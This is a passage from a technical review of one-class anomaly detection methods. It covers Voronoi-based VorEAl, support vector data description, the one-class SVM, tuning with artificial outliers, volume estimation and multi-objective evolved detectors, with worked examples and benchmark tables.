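The experiments did not test one-class training, because the training sets contained labelled anomalies. Known anomalies help a Voronoi diagram even in regions where none of them lie, because a cell that contains them also covers the empty space beyond them. In the unit square example, all the normal points lie between 0.2 and 0.4 on both features, and the three known anomalies are towards the top right corner. A normal site at (0.3, 0.3) and an anomaly site at (0.8, 0.8) classify every training point correctly. The border between them is the line where the two features sum to 1.1, so the detector flags about 40% of the square, most of it far from any training point.

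It still accepts the other 60%, including the top-left and bottom-right corners. How much known anomalies help therefore depends on where they lie. If they surround the normal data, optimising accuracy alone can produce a detector that encloses that data, but if they all lie on one side, the detector's boundary on the other sides depends on the volume objectives. Removing the labelled anomalies from the training sets while keeping the same test sets would have separated the effect of the anomalies from that of the volume objectives.

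The random test anomalies cause a different problem. If they are spread evenly over the empty area, their detection rate is the share of that area that the detector flags, which is very nearly what the empty-volume objective measures. In that case, the good results for versions that include empty volume show that the evolutionary search can raise this objective without ruining accuracy. But they provide little evidence that detectors that flag a large area also catch real anomalies, and the V-detector's results on network traffic suggest that they may not.

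Random points are also easy to catch, because few of them fall close to the normal data. Suppose a detector accepts everything between 0.15 and 0.45 on both features, an area of 0.09 when 0.04 would be enough. It would still catch about 95% of anomalies spread evenly over the empty part of the square, but it would miss the 5% near the normal data, where an attacker who imitates ordinary behaviour would aim.

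Artificial problems are also limited because the choice of which class to call "normal" can be arbitrary. The two spirals have the same shape, so either could be the normal one. In a real application, normal data come from a working machine or network, while anomalies may have many unrelated causes and no common shape.

All six problems also had only two features, which is the easiest case for VorEAl. With two features, it can compute cell volumes exactly, and 100 sites are enough to draw a detailed border. Success on these problems is not evidence that compactness or empty volume would remain useful with dozens of features.

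### Training on normal data alone

If all the training points are normal, the accuracy objective becomes one minus the false alarm rate on the training data. Optimizing it together with empty volume then involves almost the same trade-off between false alarms and accepted volume as finding a minimum-volume set, so VorEAl could in principle run as a true one-class method.

Accuracy on the training points doesn't measure false alarms on new ones. If 96 normal points are spread uniformly over the box in the unit square, as in the earlier tables, their convex hull has about 12 sides on average, so one normal site and about 12 anomaly sites can reproduce the hull exactly. The table compares three detectors, with anomalies assumed to be uniform over the square.

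| Accepted region | Training accuracy | Empty volume | False alarm rate on new normal data | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 100% | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Box | 100% | 0.960 | 0% | 4% |
| Convex hull of the training points | 100% | 0.965 | about 12% | 3.5% |

The hull encloses less empty volume than the box and is equally accurate. It also fits its cell perfectly, so it scores higher on both forms of compactness. It therefore dominates the box on VorEAl's objectives, even though it detects only half a percentage point more of the anomalies and would flag about one in eight new normal inputs. The hull needs 13 sites, well below the maximum of 100, so the site limit does not rule it out.

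A designer could correct for this by holding back some normal data and choosing the committee by its false alarm rate on those points. With 100 held-back points, the hull would raise about 12 false alarms and the box none. A detector that accepts everything would also raise none, so the designer would have to set a limit on false alarms and choose the diagrams that accept the least volume within that limit.

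Another option is to put artificial anomalies into the training set. If the designer adds $M$ uniformly distributed points to $N$ normal ones and labels them as anomalies, the expected accuracy is

$$1-\frac{N\cdot(\text{false alarm rate}) + M\cdot(\text{accepted volume})}{N+M}.$$

If the false alarm rate is measured on the training data, the fraction in this formula is the weighted risk that Steinwart and colleagues minimise, with $\rho = M/N$. With 96 points of each kind, the detector that encloses the box has an expected accuracy of 98%, while those that accept or flag everything get 50%. The search can then use accuracy alone, without calculating cell volumes. In two dimensions, this alternative to VorEAl's extra objectives takes little computation and would have made a useful comparison. With many features, it has the usual problem that nearly all the artificial points fall far from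 the normal data.

### Adding the objectives gradually

*Progressively Adding Objectives* deals with the early loss of diversity that an easily attained objective can cause. The same researchers turned to this problem soon after VorEAl and presented the paper in Berlin in July 2017.

A population can lose its diversity within a few generations. Suppose one diagram in a population of 100 scores well on an easy objective. If it and all its descendants survive, and each produces one similar offspring per generation, their number doubles each generation and they fill the population after seven of VorEAl's 500 generations. Crossover between near-copies then produces little new, so progress on the harder objectives depends almost entirely on mutation.

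The proposed remedy starts with some of the objectives and gradually adds the others, ordered by a measure of their apparent complexity. *Progressively Adding Objectives* reports better results with this method than with the original VorEAl on a group of test problems.

An objective added late can also change the Pareto front without undoing the search's earlier progress. A diagram on the front stays there when a new objective is added, unless another diagram ties with it on all the old objectives and beats it on the new one. For example, adding empty volume late can remove a detector that accepts everything and keep one that encloses the normal data. Diagrams with poor accuracy but a large empty volume could still enter the front later, but by then the population would contain well-placed borders for crossover to use.

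The finding makes the 2016 comparison of objectives harder to interpret. If some combinations made the population stagnate, their scores reflected a failure of the search as well as the merits of the objectives. A combination that did badly in 2016 might do better if its objectives were added gradually. The follow-up compares VorEAl only with an improved version of itself, so it gives no new reason to prefer either version to a one-class SVM or a nearest-neighbour rule.

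Martí and colleagues had earlier suggested guiding the search towards a reference point, a set of target scores, arguing that the ideal solution is known in advance. This is true of accuracy, where the ideal is 100%. But the ideal empty volume is one minus the volume of the normal region, which is unknown before training. The highest possible compactness depends on how many cells share the normal data, so setting a target for it would also require assuming a number of cells.

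### Later uses

*Applying VorEAl for IoT Intrusion Detection* (2018), co-written by Martí, used the algorithm to detect intrusions in networks of connected devices such as household sensors. To cope with the size of the problem, it replaced exact volumes with a heuristic approximation whose computational complexity is only linear. The modified algorithm outperformed other researchers' earlier methods for the same problem. This is the best evidence that VorEAl can be useful in more than two dimensions, though the labelled diagrams may have contributed as much to the gain as the approximate volumes did.

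An approximation of this kind doesn't have to give the right volumes, because non-dominated sorting uses only the order of the scores. But it must rank whole diagrams correctly, not just individual cells. Suppose an approximation uses the square root of each cell's area. One empty anomaly cell of area 0.5 then scores 0.71, while two cells of area 0.2 score a total of 0.89, although they cover less space. Evolution would favour dividing empty space into more cells, even if this flagged no more of it.

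No independent group seems to have published a replication of the VorEAl experiments. Voronoi cells are still used for anomaly detection, but in simpler forms. *Stochastic Voronoi Ensembles for Anomaly Detection* (2026) builds many diagrams from randomly sampled data points and combines their scores, without evolving the diagrams or otherwise optimising the cell borders. The cells still adapt to the data, because dense regions supply more of the sampled points and so have smaller cells than sparse regions.

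Every site in these diagrams is a data point, so no cell exists only to represent empty space. An input far from all the data still falls into the cell of the nearest site. A detector of this kind therefore can't give each cell a single label, the way VorEAl does. It has to score inputs near the site differently from distant inputs in the same cell.

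## Enclosing normal data in the smallest sphere: support vector data description

Support vector data description (SVDD), which Tax and Duin introduced in 1999, describes only the normal data. It fits the smallest sphere that holds most of the training points and flags every input outside it, so it doesn't have to cover the empty space piece by piece with spheres, boxes or Voronoi sites.

The method chooses a centre $a$ and a radius $R$ by solving

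$$\min_{R,\,a,\,\xi}\; R^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x_i-a\rVert^2 \le R^2+\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0.$$

Here $\xi_i$ is the amount by which the squared distance of training point $x_i$ from the centre exceeds $R^2$. It is zero for points inside the sphere. The user sets $C$, which controls how heavily points outside the sphere are penalised.

### Four points and an outlier

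Suppose the training points are the four corners of the normal box in the unit square, where each feature is either 0.2 or 0.4. The smallest circle around them has its centre at (0.3, 0.3), a squared radius of 0.02 and an area of 0.063.

Adding a faulty reading at (0.7, 0.3) brings the data to five points. If $C$ is large, the circle has to hold all of them. Its centre moves to (0.44, 0.3), its radius grows to 0.26, and its area more than triples to 0.212.

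With $C=0.4$, leaving the faulty reading outside the circle gives a slightly lower objective than enclosing it. The best circle has its centre at (0.4, 0.3) and a squared radius of 0.05. The outlier's squared distance from this centre is 0.09, so the objective is $0.05+0.4\times0.04=0.066$, compared with 0.0676 for the circle that holds everything. The original circle would give 0.076, because the outlier is further from its centre. An outlier therefore shifts the circle even when left outside it, though here the accepted area is still 0.157.

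The solution gives each training point a weight $\alpha_i$ between 0 and $C$. The weights add up to 1, and the centre is the weighted average $a=\sum_i\alpha_i x_i$. Points inside the sphere have a weight of 0, points outside have a weight of $C$, and points on the surface can have any weight from 0 to $C$. In the example with $C=0.4$, the outlier has a weight of 0.4, the two left corners have weights of 0.3 each, and the right corners have weights of 0. The points with positive weights are the support vectors, and the detector can discard all the others after training.

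Each point outside the sphere has weight $C$, and the weights sum to 1, so at most $1/C$ points can be outside. As a fraction of the $N$ training points, this limit is $\nu=1/(NC)$, which is easier to choose than $C$. With 1,000 training points and $\nu=0.05$, up to 50 points can be outside, and no single outlier can have more than 2% of the weight. Five training points are too few to limit an outlier's influence in this way.

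The fraction of training points that are support vectors estimates the false alarm rate on new data. If a point is not a support vector, training without it produces the same sphere, which still contains the point. Only a support vector can fall outside the sphere when it is left out of training.

### A flexible boundary from one sphere

A sphere is a poor fit for normal data shaped like a crescent. SVDD gets around this with a kernel, a function that takes the place of the inner product $x\cdot y$. Both the training problem and the distance from a new input to the centre depend on the data only through inner products, so replacing them is equivalent to mapping the data into a feature space with many more dimensions and fitting the sphere there. Tax and Duin use the Gaussian kernel

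$$K(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/s^2\right),$$

where the user sets the width $s$. The detector then accepts a new input $z$ if

$$\sum_i \alpha_i K(z,x_i)\ \ge\ t$$

for a threshold $t$ that depends on the radius. Each support vector contributes a bump of width $s$ to the sum, and the accepted region is wherever the bumps add up to at least $t$. In input space this region can bend, have holes, or consist of separate pieces.

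When $s$ is very large, the boundary becomes the original sphere. When $s$ is very small, nearly every training point becomes a support vector, and the sum resembles an estimate of the density of normal data.

### The one-class SVM

Bernhard Schölkopf and three colleagues developed the one-class SVM at about the same time. It separates the training data from the origin of the feature space with a flat boundary, a hyperplane, placed as far from the origin as possible. If $\Phi(x)$ is the position of $x$ in feature space, the problem is

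$$\min_{w,\,\rho,\,\xi}\; \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2-\nu\rho+\frac1N\sum_i\xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\Phi(x_i)\ge\rho-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge0.$$

The detector accepts $z$ if $w\cdot\Phi(z)\ge\rho$. As before, $\nu$ limits the fraction of training points on the wrong side.

Without a kernel, a one-class SVM trained on the four corners of the box accepts 92% of the unit square, while SVDD accepts 6.3%. The SVM's hyperplane is the line where the features sum to 0.4, and the SVM accepts everything beyond it.

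With a Gaussian kernel, SVDD and the one-class SVM are the same method. Because $K(x,x)=1$ for every input, all inputs lie at a distance of 1 from the origin in feature space. The squared distance from an input to the SVDD centre $a$ is then $1-2a\cdot\Phi(x)+\lVert a\rVert^2$, so requiring it to be at most $R^2$ is the same as requiring $a\cdot\Phi(x)$ to be at least some constant, which means the input must lie on one side of a hyperplane, as in the one-class SVM. *Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification* (2018) proves that the two models correspond one to one when all data have length 1, and Ruff and colleagues note that they are equivalent for any kernel that gives every input the same length.

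### Why normal data cannot settle the width

If two normal training points are 0.4 apart and no outliers are allowed, then by symmetry each has a weight of 0.5 and lies on the boundary. With $s=0.3$, the sum of the bumps is 0.64 at the midpoint and 0.58 at the training points, so the detector accepts the space between them. With $s=0.2$, the sum is 0.37 at the midpoint and 0.51 at the training points, so the accepted region splits into two pieces, each less than 0.02 across. The split occurs when the width $s$ falls below about 0.26.

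Held-out normal data can show that a width is too small, because the detector will flag many of the points, but can't show that it is too large. According to *Model Selection for Anomaly Detection* (2017), ordinary cross-validation cannot choose the width because of the lack of anomalies.

A user who tolerates a 5% false alarm rate can adjust $s$ or $\nu$ until about 5% of training points are support vectors, but Tax and Duin point out that this fixes only one of the two settings. Many pairs of values meet the target, and the resulting detectors can accept very different amounts of empty space as normal.

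Some rules compute a width from normal data alone. Chaudhuri, Kakde and colleagues (2017), in *The Mean and Median Criterion for Automatic Kernel Bandwidth Selection*, propose one that is quick to calculate and competitive with earlier rules. *Peak Criterion for Choosing Gaussian Kernel Bandwidth in Support Vector Data Description* (2016) picks the width at which the second derivative of the optimal training objective with respect to $s$ first reaches zero. Such rules replace an assumption about anomalies with one about what a good boundary looks like.

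### Tuning with artificial outliers

Tax and Duin's 2001 solution is to choose the pair of settings that accepts little volume as well as few support vectors. They scatter artificial outliers uniformly around the normal data and minimise

$$\Lambda(s,\nu)=\lambda\,\frac{\text{support vectors}}{N}+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{\text{artificial outliers accepted}}{\text{artificial outliers drawn}}.$$

The first fraction estimates the false alarm rate and the second estimates the accepted volume. This is the weighted risk of Steinwart and colleagues with $\lambda=1/(1+\rho)$. Tax and Duin chose $\lambda=0.5$, which corresponds to $\rho=1$, and found that the results changed little for $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.9 in nearly all cases.

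Tax and Duin keep the artificial outliers close to the data by drawing them from an SVDD sphere fitted without a kernel, instead of from a box. If normal data fill a 12-dimensional sphere, only about 33 of 100,000 points drawn from the smallest box around it would land inside the sphere.

To draw a uniform point from a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, they draw a vector from a Gaussian distribution, which gives a random direction, and then change its length to $u^{1/d}$, where $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. (The paper prints the exponent as $2/d$, which would crowd the points towards the centre.)

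The main test used images that contain two textures, such as two arrangements of straw. Tax and Duin trained on 400 patches of one texture, each with 256 pixels, and treated the other texture as the anomaly. They compressed the patches to 160, 35 or 12 features and drew 100,000 artificial outliers. The table gives averages over five runs for the first image. The last column shows the lowest average error among 12 settings chosen by hand. Identifying the best of these settings requires real anomalies.

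| Features | Outliers drawn in | Artificial outliers accepted | False alarm rate | Real anomalies missed | Average error | Best by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | sphere | 0.00% | 4.9% | 41.9% | 23.4% | 10.1% |
| 35 | sphere | 1.44% | 3.0% | 40.0% | 21.5% | 8.5% |
| 12 | sphere | 4.99% | 6.5% | 15.6% | 11.1% | 9.0% |
| 12 | box | 0.01% | 1.6% | 50.7% | 26.2% | 8.6% |

The last column hardly changes, so SVDD worked with 160 features, but the tuning failed. A sphere 10% wider than the normal region has about 3 times its volume in 12 dimensions, 28 times in 35, and 4 million times in 160. When no artificial outlier lands in the accepted region, the second term of $\Lambda$ is zero for every reasonable setting, and the criterion selects the setting with the fewest support vectors. That favours a very wide kernel and a loose boundary. The box caused the same failure with only 12 features.

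Tax and Duin put the practical limit at about 30 dimensions. That seems high, because with 35 features the tuned detector still had two and a half times the error of the best setting chosen by hand.

A good volume estimate did not guarantee good detection either. On the third image, the tuned detector accepted only 9.9% of artificial outliers but missed 98.9% of real anomalies. The anomalous texture had shorter straws than the normal one, and its patches formed a tight cluster inside the normal region, so a smaller sphere around the normal data would not have excluded them. Tax and Duin got much better results by training on the anomalous texture instead.

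They also trained SVDD on 400 handwritten threes, each reduced from 1,024 pixels to about 30 features. The support vectors made up 11% of the training set, and the detector rejected 24 of 200 new threes, or 12%. One of the rejected images was a thirteen that the software had failed to split into two digits. The fraction of support vectors was thus a good estimate of the false alarm rate, but they did not test how many other digits the detector would reject.

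### Measuring volume in stages

*Novelty Detection Model Selection Using Volume Estimation* (Meeds, 2005) keeps the uniform assumption but estimates volume with a method better suited to high dimensions. The method also works for any detector with a bounded accepted region, so it can compare an SVM with, say, a mixture of Gaussians. The user sets a target false alarm rate, and cross-validation on normal data eliminates every model whose rate differs from the target by more than 15% of the target value. The method then selects the remaining model with the smallest volume.

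To estimate the volume, the algorithm starts with a small ball inside the accepted region and surrounds it with a series of larger balls, each with about twice the volume of the one before, until the last ball encloses the whole region. At each stage, the algorithm draws random points from the part of the accepted region inside one ball and counts how many also fall inside the next smaller ball. If 6,000 of 10,000 do, the larger part has about 1.67 times the volume of the smaller one. Multiplying the first ball's known volume by these ratios gives the volume of the region. Each ratio is between 1 and 2, so no stage depends on a rare event.

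Drawing points uniformly from an irregular region is the hard part. Meeds uses a random walk called hit-and-run, which picks a random direction from the current point and jumps to a random accepted point along that line. The walk can cross a gap between separate pieces of the region in one jump. A modified version takes its directions from earlier points, so it moves more often along the region's long axes.

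In one test, the region was a ten-dimensional ellipsoid with one axis ten times as long as the others. The enclosing ball has a billion times its volume, so direct sampling with about a million points found no points inside the ellipsoid in any of ten runs. The modified walk's average error was about 6%. On three separate spheres in ten dimensions, the walk underestimated the volume by about 21%, and direct sampling was more accurate.

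Meeds then compared four kinds of model on six data sets with 2 to 32 features, at five target false alarm rates. Picking the model with the smallest estimated volume gave the lowest miss rate in 25 of the 30 cases, compared with 13 for direct sampling. In five of the 30 cases, only one kind of model met the false alarm target, so both methods were bound to succeed. In the other 25, picking by smallest estimated volume succeeded 20 times and direct sampling 8 times. The comparison included only the smallest model of each kind, so it does not show that a larger model of the same kind would have done worse.

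Staged estimation could find a much better detector than direct sampling. With the letter A as the normal class, 16 features and a target of 1%, the detector chosen by staged estimation missed 9.9% of other letters, while the one chosen by direct sampling missed 34.8%. But the best available detector can still be poor. On yeast protein data, the detector chosen at a 1% target missed 97.8% of anomalies.

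### Training with one class or two

Artificial outliers can also serve as a second training class. Davenport and colleagues compared the two uses on the five data sets described earlier, with a target false alarm rate of 10%. In the one-class version, they trained a one-class SVM on normal data and used artificial points only to choose its settings. In the two-class version, they trained an ordinary SVM to separate normal data from artificial points, with separate penalties for errors on each class.

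They tried three ways of generating the points. Independent sampling draws them uniformly from a box around the data. Thinning draws ten times as many and repeatedly removes a point from the closest pair, which spreads the rest more evenly. Manifold sampling repeatedly picks a random training point and draws a point from a small sphere around it, then thins the results. The sphere's radius is the average distance from a training point to its tenth-nearest neighbour, so the generated points stay close to the data.

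The score for a detector $G$ is

$$\frac{\max\{0.9-P(G),\,0\}}{0.1}+\text{miss rate},$$

where $P(G)$ is the share of normal inputs it accepts. Accepting 85% of normal inputs instead of 90% thus adds 0.5. The miss rate comes either from uniform points, in which case it is the accepted volume, or from the real second class. The table gives average scores over 30 splits of the data, where lower is better. The one-class columns use whichever sampling method did best.

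| Data set | Features | One-class, uniform anomalies | Two-class manifold, uniform anomalies | One-class, real anomalies | Two-class manifold, real anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 2 | 1.36 | 0.44 | 1.30 | 0.29 |
| Thyroid | 5 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Heart | 13 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Ringnorm | 20 | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.020 | 0.015 |

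The two-class version did better in nine of the ten comparisons, although the differences for thyroid are small compared with the variation between splits. On the banana data, the one-class SVM accepted only about 81% of normal inputs on average, and the penalty for this accounts for most of its score. Its median score was 0.50, much closer to the two-class median of 0.40, so a minority of bad runs caused most of the difference in average score. Davenport and colleagues suspect that the two-class method does better partly because it estimates its error rates more accurately.

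Volume can be a misleading measure of a detector's quality, as the heart data show. With independent sampling, the two-class SVM accepted 13.6% of the space and missed 41% of real anomalies. With manifold sampling, it accepted only 0.2% of the space but missed 61% of the anomalies, while the share of normal inputs it accepted rose only from 88% to 92%. Some features in this data set take only a few values, and Davenport and colleagues think distance-based sampling suits such features badly.

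### Fitting an ellipsoid instead

A sphere encloses a lot of empty space when the normal data form a long, thin shape. If the data extend four times as far in one direction as in each of the others, the smallest sphere around them has 4 times the area of the smallest ellipse in two dimensions, and about 260,000 times the volume of the smallest ellipsoid in ten.

Sohrab, Raitoharju and colleagues (2020), in *Ellipsoidal Subspace Support Vector Data Description*, replace the distance in the SVDD constraint with one that allows for the shape of the data:

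$$(x_i-a)^{\mathsf T}E^{-1}(x_i-a)\le R^2+\xi_i.$$

The matrix $E$ records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Using it is equivalent to rescaling the data to vary equally in every direction and then fitting a sphere. The method also projects the data into fewer dimensions, alternating between fitting the ellipsoid and adjusting the projection to tighten the fit.

The table compares the Gaussian-kernel versions by the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of normal inputs accepted. Each figure is an average over the classes used in turn as the normal class. The ellipsoid column gives the best result from seven variants for each data set.

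| Data set | Features | Sphere (SVDD) | Ellipsoid with projection | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 0.894 | 0.881 | 0.589 |
| Bankruptcy | 6 | 0.714 | 0.764 | 0.594 |
| Happiness survey | 6 | 0.510 | 0.486 | 0.525 |
| Seeds | 7 | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.674 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 0.552 | 0.804 | 0.452 |
| Sonar | 60 | 0.592 | 0.590 | 0.543 |

The ellipsoid made a large difference only on the ionosphere data, which are radar measurements. Sohrab and colleagues suggest that their method helps most when the data have many features, but it did not help on the sonar data, which have the most features. Picking the best of seven variants after testing also makes the method look better than it is. All the methods used labelled anomalies to choose their settings, so the results do not show how well they would work for a user who has only normal data.

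With a Gaussian kernel and matching settings, SVDD and the one-class SVM are the same detector, yet their scores on the iris data differ by 0.3. The difference must come from the settings or the software. On five of the six data sets, the gap between the two detectors' scores is larger than the gain from replacing the sphere with an ellipsoid.

### Recent benchmarks

The one-class SVM remains popular, although it scales badly to large data sets, as *Decomposing one-class support vector machine into an ensemble* (2026) notes. Newer methods and some simpler ones usually outperform it.

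*Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (Bershtman and Cohen, 2026) compares 18 methods on 47 data sets from ADBench, a standard collection. The measure is the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal input. Random guessing would give 50%. After training on normal data alone, the one-class SVM averaged 75.6%. Scoring inputs by their distance to the nearest training points gave 85.1%, and the best method, which adapts a large pretrained network to each data set, reached 85.9%.

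ADBench may favour nearest-neighbour methods. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *MacrOData* that its anomalies mostly resemble random noise in every feature at once, which makes them easy to detect by distance. Their collection has 2,446 data sets with more varied anomalies. On these, the one-class SVM had an average rank of 8.15 among 14 methods, slightly worse than the middle rank of 7.5. The nearest-neighbour method averaged 6.68, an ensemble of Gaussian mixtures 4.88, and a pretrained network called OutFormer 4.84.

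Neither benchmark tuned the SVM's width by volume. Bershtman and Cohen used recommended settings, while Ding and colleagues averaged the results over a range of settings, which lowers the average for a method that works well only at the right width. Pretrained networks avoid this problem because they need no tuning on each new data set.

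## Other one-class classifiers trained on several objectives

Tax and Duin chose SVDD's settings using a weighted sum of false alarms and accepted volume, with the weight fixed in advance. VorEAl instead keeps such objectives separate during training. Curry and Heywood (2007) do the same in *One-Class Learning with Multi-Objective Genetic Programming*, using genetic programming to evolve small computer programs. Each program outputs a single number, which it computes with up to 256 instructions that add, subtract, multiply or divide features and intermediate results.

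### Accepting a stretch of output

Genetic programming usually classifies an input by checking whether the program's output is above zero. Curry and Heywood argue that this fails when one class is missing from the training data, because the program's output for an input from that class is as likely to be above zero as below it.

In the unit square example, normal points lie between 0.2 and 0.4 on both features. A program that computes $1-x_1-x_2$ gives these points outputs from 0.2 to 0.6, so a threshold at zero accepts them all, but it also accepts half the square. The detector flags an anomaly at (0.9, 0.9), whose output is −0.8, but accepts one at (0.05, 0.05), whose output of 0.9 is higher than that of any normal input.

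Curry and Heywood replace the threshold with a local membership function, a bell curve placed over the outputs of normal training points. If those outputs have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, an input with output $g$ gets the confidence

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(g-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

and the detector accepts it if the confidence exceeds a cutoff between 0 and 1. If normal points are uniform over the box, $\mu$ is 0.4 and $\sigma$ is about 0.082. A cutoff of 0.05 then accepts outputs from 0.2 to 0.6, and the detector flags both anomalies.

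The accepted region is now a diagonal band that covers 24% of the square, half the area that the threshold accepts but six times the area of the box. The band reaches the edges of the square, so an input at (0.6, 0.05) is accepted. Limiting a program's output does not limit every feature, and a program that uses only 3 of 40 features places no limit on the other 37.

Several programs together can enclose the data more tightly. Suppose one program outputs the first feature, another outputs the second, and each accepts values from 0.2 to 0.4. A detector that requires both programs to accept an input accepts exactly the box, an area of 0.04, while one that requires only one vote accepts an area of 0.36.

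### Artificial outliers and four objectives

Curry and Heywood use artificial outliers as training examples, generating them uniformly in a sphere around the normal data, as Tax and Duin did for tuning. They generated 10,000 outliers for data with six or nine features, but 100,000 for data with 13 features, where 10,000 often led to detectors that flagged everything. To save time, the algorithm evaluates programs on about 100 points at once, favouring outliers that were difficult for earlier programs or that it has not used recently.

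For each program, the algorithm sorts the outputs and divides them into runs of normal points and runs of outliers. It places the bell curve over the run of normal points that is best separated from its neighbours. The separation between two runs is the distance between their means divided by $\sqrt{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2}$, where $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are their standard deviations.

Each program then gets a score on four objectives:

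- accept as many normal points as possible
- accept few normal points that other programs already accept
- separate the accepted run from the neighbouring outliers as widely as possible
- use few instructions

Only the separation objective concerns empty space. When the algorithm later decides which programs to keep, it replaces this objective with the number of artificial outliers accepted, which estimates the volume of input space accepted.

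The overlap objective divides the problem among the programs. A program that accepts 60 common normal points does not dominate one that accepts 20 unusual normal ones if the second overlaps less with the others. This protects rare kinds of normal behaviour, which VorEAl's multiplicative compactness tends to neglect. However, it also protects some nearly useless programs, because a short program that accepts no outliers and only one normal point, which no other program accepts, is very hard to dominate.

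The algorithm divides the normal data into groups and keeps an archive of ten good programs for each group. At the end, it removes duplicates and any program that accepts too many artificial outliers, and the remaining programs vote. The user chooses how many votes a point needs to be accepted, instead of choosing a single program from the Pareto front. Requiring more votes shrinks the accepted region but works against the overlap objective, because if each program specialises in different normal points, few normal points will get many votes.

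### Results on nine data sets

The 2007 experiments used three medical data sets, each with between 105 and 181 training points from a single class, which is called "normal" here. Curry and Heywood ran their algorithm 50 times on each data set and compared it with a one-class SVM and with a two-class SVM trained on the same artificial outliers. The table shows accuracy on test data with real anomalies. The "flag everything" column is calculated from the number of test points in each class.

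| Data set | Features | Flag everything | Evolved programs, median | Evolved programs, best | One-class SVM, best | Two-class SVM, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 9 | 65.5% | 70.1% | 90.8% | 96.0% | 85.1% |
| Liver | 6 | 58.1% | 66.3% | 72.1% | 65.1% | 57.0% |
| Heart | 13 | 54.7% | 57.3% | 77.3% | 66.7% | 68.0% |

The evolved programs had the best single result on two of the three data sets, but a typical run was only three to eight percentage points more accurate than flagging every input as an anomaly. Finding the best of 50 runs also requires labelled anomalies. The one-class SVM had nine settings of $\nu$ and a fixed kernel width, so it had fewer chances to produce a good result.

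On the breast data, one of the best solutions had a detection rate of about 99% and a false alarm rate of 25%. Detecting every anomaly raised the false alarm rate to at least 60%. On the liver and heart data, the lowest false alarm rates with full detection were about 70% and 76%. The one-class SVM matched the result on the heart data, while neither SVM detected every anomaly in the liver data.

In *One-Class Genetic Programming*, Curry and Heywood (2009) test an improved version of their method on six larger data sets with 14 to 40 features. The new version gives each feature its own radius, instead of using the feature with the widest range to set one radius for the sphere of outliers. With a single radius, if one feature has a range of 1 and another a range of 0.01, a circle with a radius of 0.5 places only about 1.3% of outliers within the second feature's normal range. A program can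 then reject nearly all the outliers by checking that feature alone.

It also places the bell curve over the densest cluster of outputs, even if the cluster contains some artificial outliers, and penalises the program for accepting those outliers. Placing the curve there is sensible because some uniformly generated outliers inevitably fall among the normal data.

The clustering version gave the best results on two data sets, one of census records and one of printed letters in which vowels were the normal class. It came second on three others, behind a bottleneck neural network, which compresses each input and tries to reconstruct it. The bottleneck network and the version without clustering tied for first on the remaining data set, which also contained census records. Curry and Heywood plot the detection and false alarm rates but do not list them, and for the evolved programs they plot only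 the best results from 50 runs.

The two-class SVM was practically useless on five of the six data sets. Curry and Heywood conclude that adding artificial outliers is not enough if the learning objective is wrong. But Davenport and colleagues got good results from a two-class SVM by setting separate penalties for errors on each class. Without such penalties, training on far more outliers than normal points heavily penalizes accepted volume. In the 2007 heart data, 100,000 outliers and 105 normal points correspond to $\rho \approx 950$, and flagging every point as an outlier is 99.9% accurate on the training set. A two-class SVM with adjusted penalties would have been a better test of whether the problem needs several objectives.

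### Closed ellipsoids from a combined objective

Moya and Hush (1996), in *Network Constraints and Multiobjective Optimization for One-Class Classification*, designed a neural network whose accepted regions are always closed, whereas a program's accepted region can stretch across the whole input space. Moya had found, in *One-class generalization in second-order backpropagation networks for image classification*, that a linear network could recognise new views of vehicles it had trained on but could not do one-class classification. Using second-order inputs, which include products of features, solved this problem.

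Products make closed boundaries possible but do not guarantee them. In the unit square, the rule $100(x_1-0.3)^2+100(x_2-0.3)^2<1$ accepts a circle of radius 0.1. Changing the plus sign to a minus turns the boundary into a hyperbola, and the rule then accepts an input at (0.9, 0.9). A quadratic boundary of this kind is a closed ellipsoid only if all the eigenvalues of its matrix are positive. Moya and Hush's constraints keep them positive while letting training adjust each ellipsoid's size, shape, position and orientation independently. With several ellipsoids, the network can enclose normal data that form separate clusters.

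Moya and Hush train a network to reduce both classification error and the size of its boundaries. The size objective keeps empty space out of the accepted region, so the network needs no artificial outliers. They add or multiply the two objectives to get one number, so training produces a single solution instead of a Pareto front to choose from.

The result depends on how the objectives are combined. A plain product of error and size is zero whenever the error is zero, however large the ellipsoid is. In a plain sum, an objective with a much larger range can dominate the other. Based on their experiments, Moya and Hush recommend bounded, normalised functions. They found that the network learned compact, closed boundaries on the iris data from the normal class alone.

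### Evolved bit strings for network traffic

In 2007, Haag, Lamont and colleagues applied negative selection with two objectives to the 1999 Lincoln Laboratory traffic that González also used (*An Artificial Immune System-Inspired Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithm*). They encoded each packet header as a string of bits. The algorithm keeps the random strings that match no packet from a day of normal traffic. A threshold sets how much of packet space each string covers. Raising the threshold from 37% to 42% reduced the number of surviving strings for the most common protocol type from 2,663 to 34, out of 4,096.

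An evolutionary algorithm then adjusts the surviving strings using labelled traffic. It tries to improve a classification score and to keep each string's region close to a preset size. The size objective concerns empty space but does not reward covering more of it. Neither objective rewards strings for covering different areas, so many could cover the same one.

The Pareto front shows trade-offs between individual strings, not between complete detectors, and Haag and colleagues leave the choice among the strings to the user. In the experiments, the threshold had a large effect on the whole detector, and Haag and colleagues chose it by comparing results on Thursday's labelled attacks. A threshold of 42% gave a detection rate of 63% and a false alarm rate of 46%. At 39%, the rates were 98% and 15%. Lowering the threshold to 37% caught 99.7% of attack packets, but the false alarm rate rose to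 17% and the run took almost six days instead of 18 hours.

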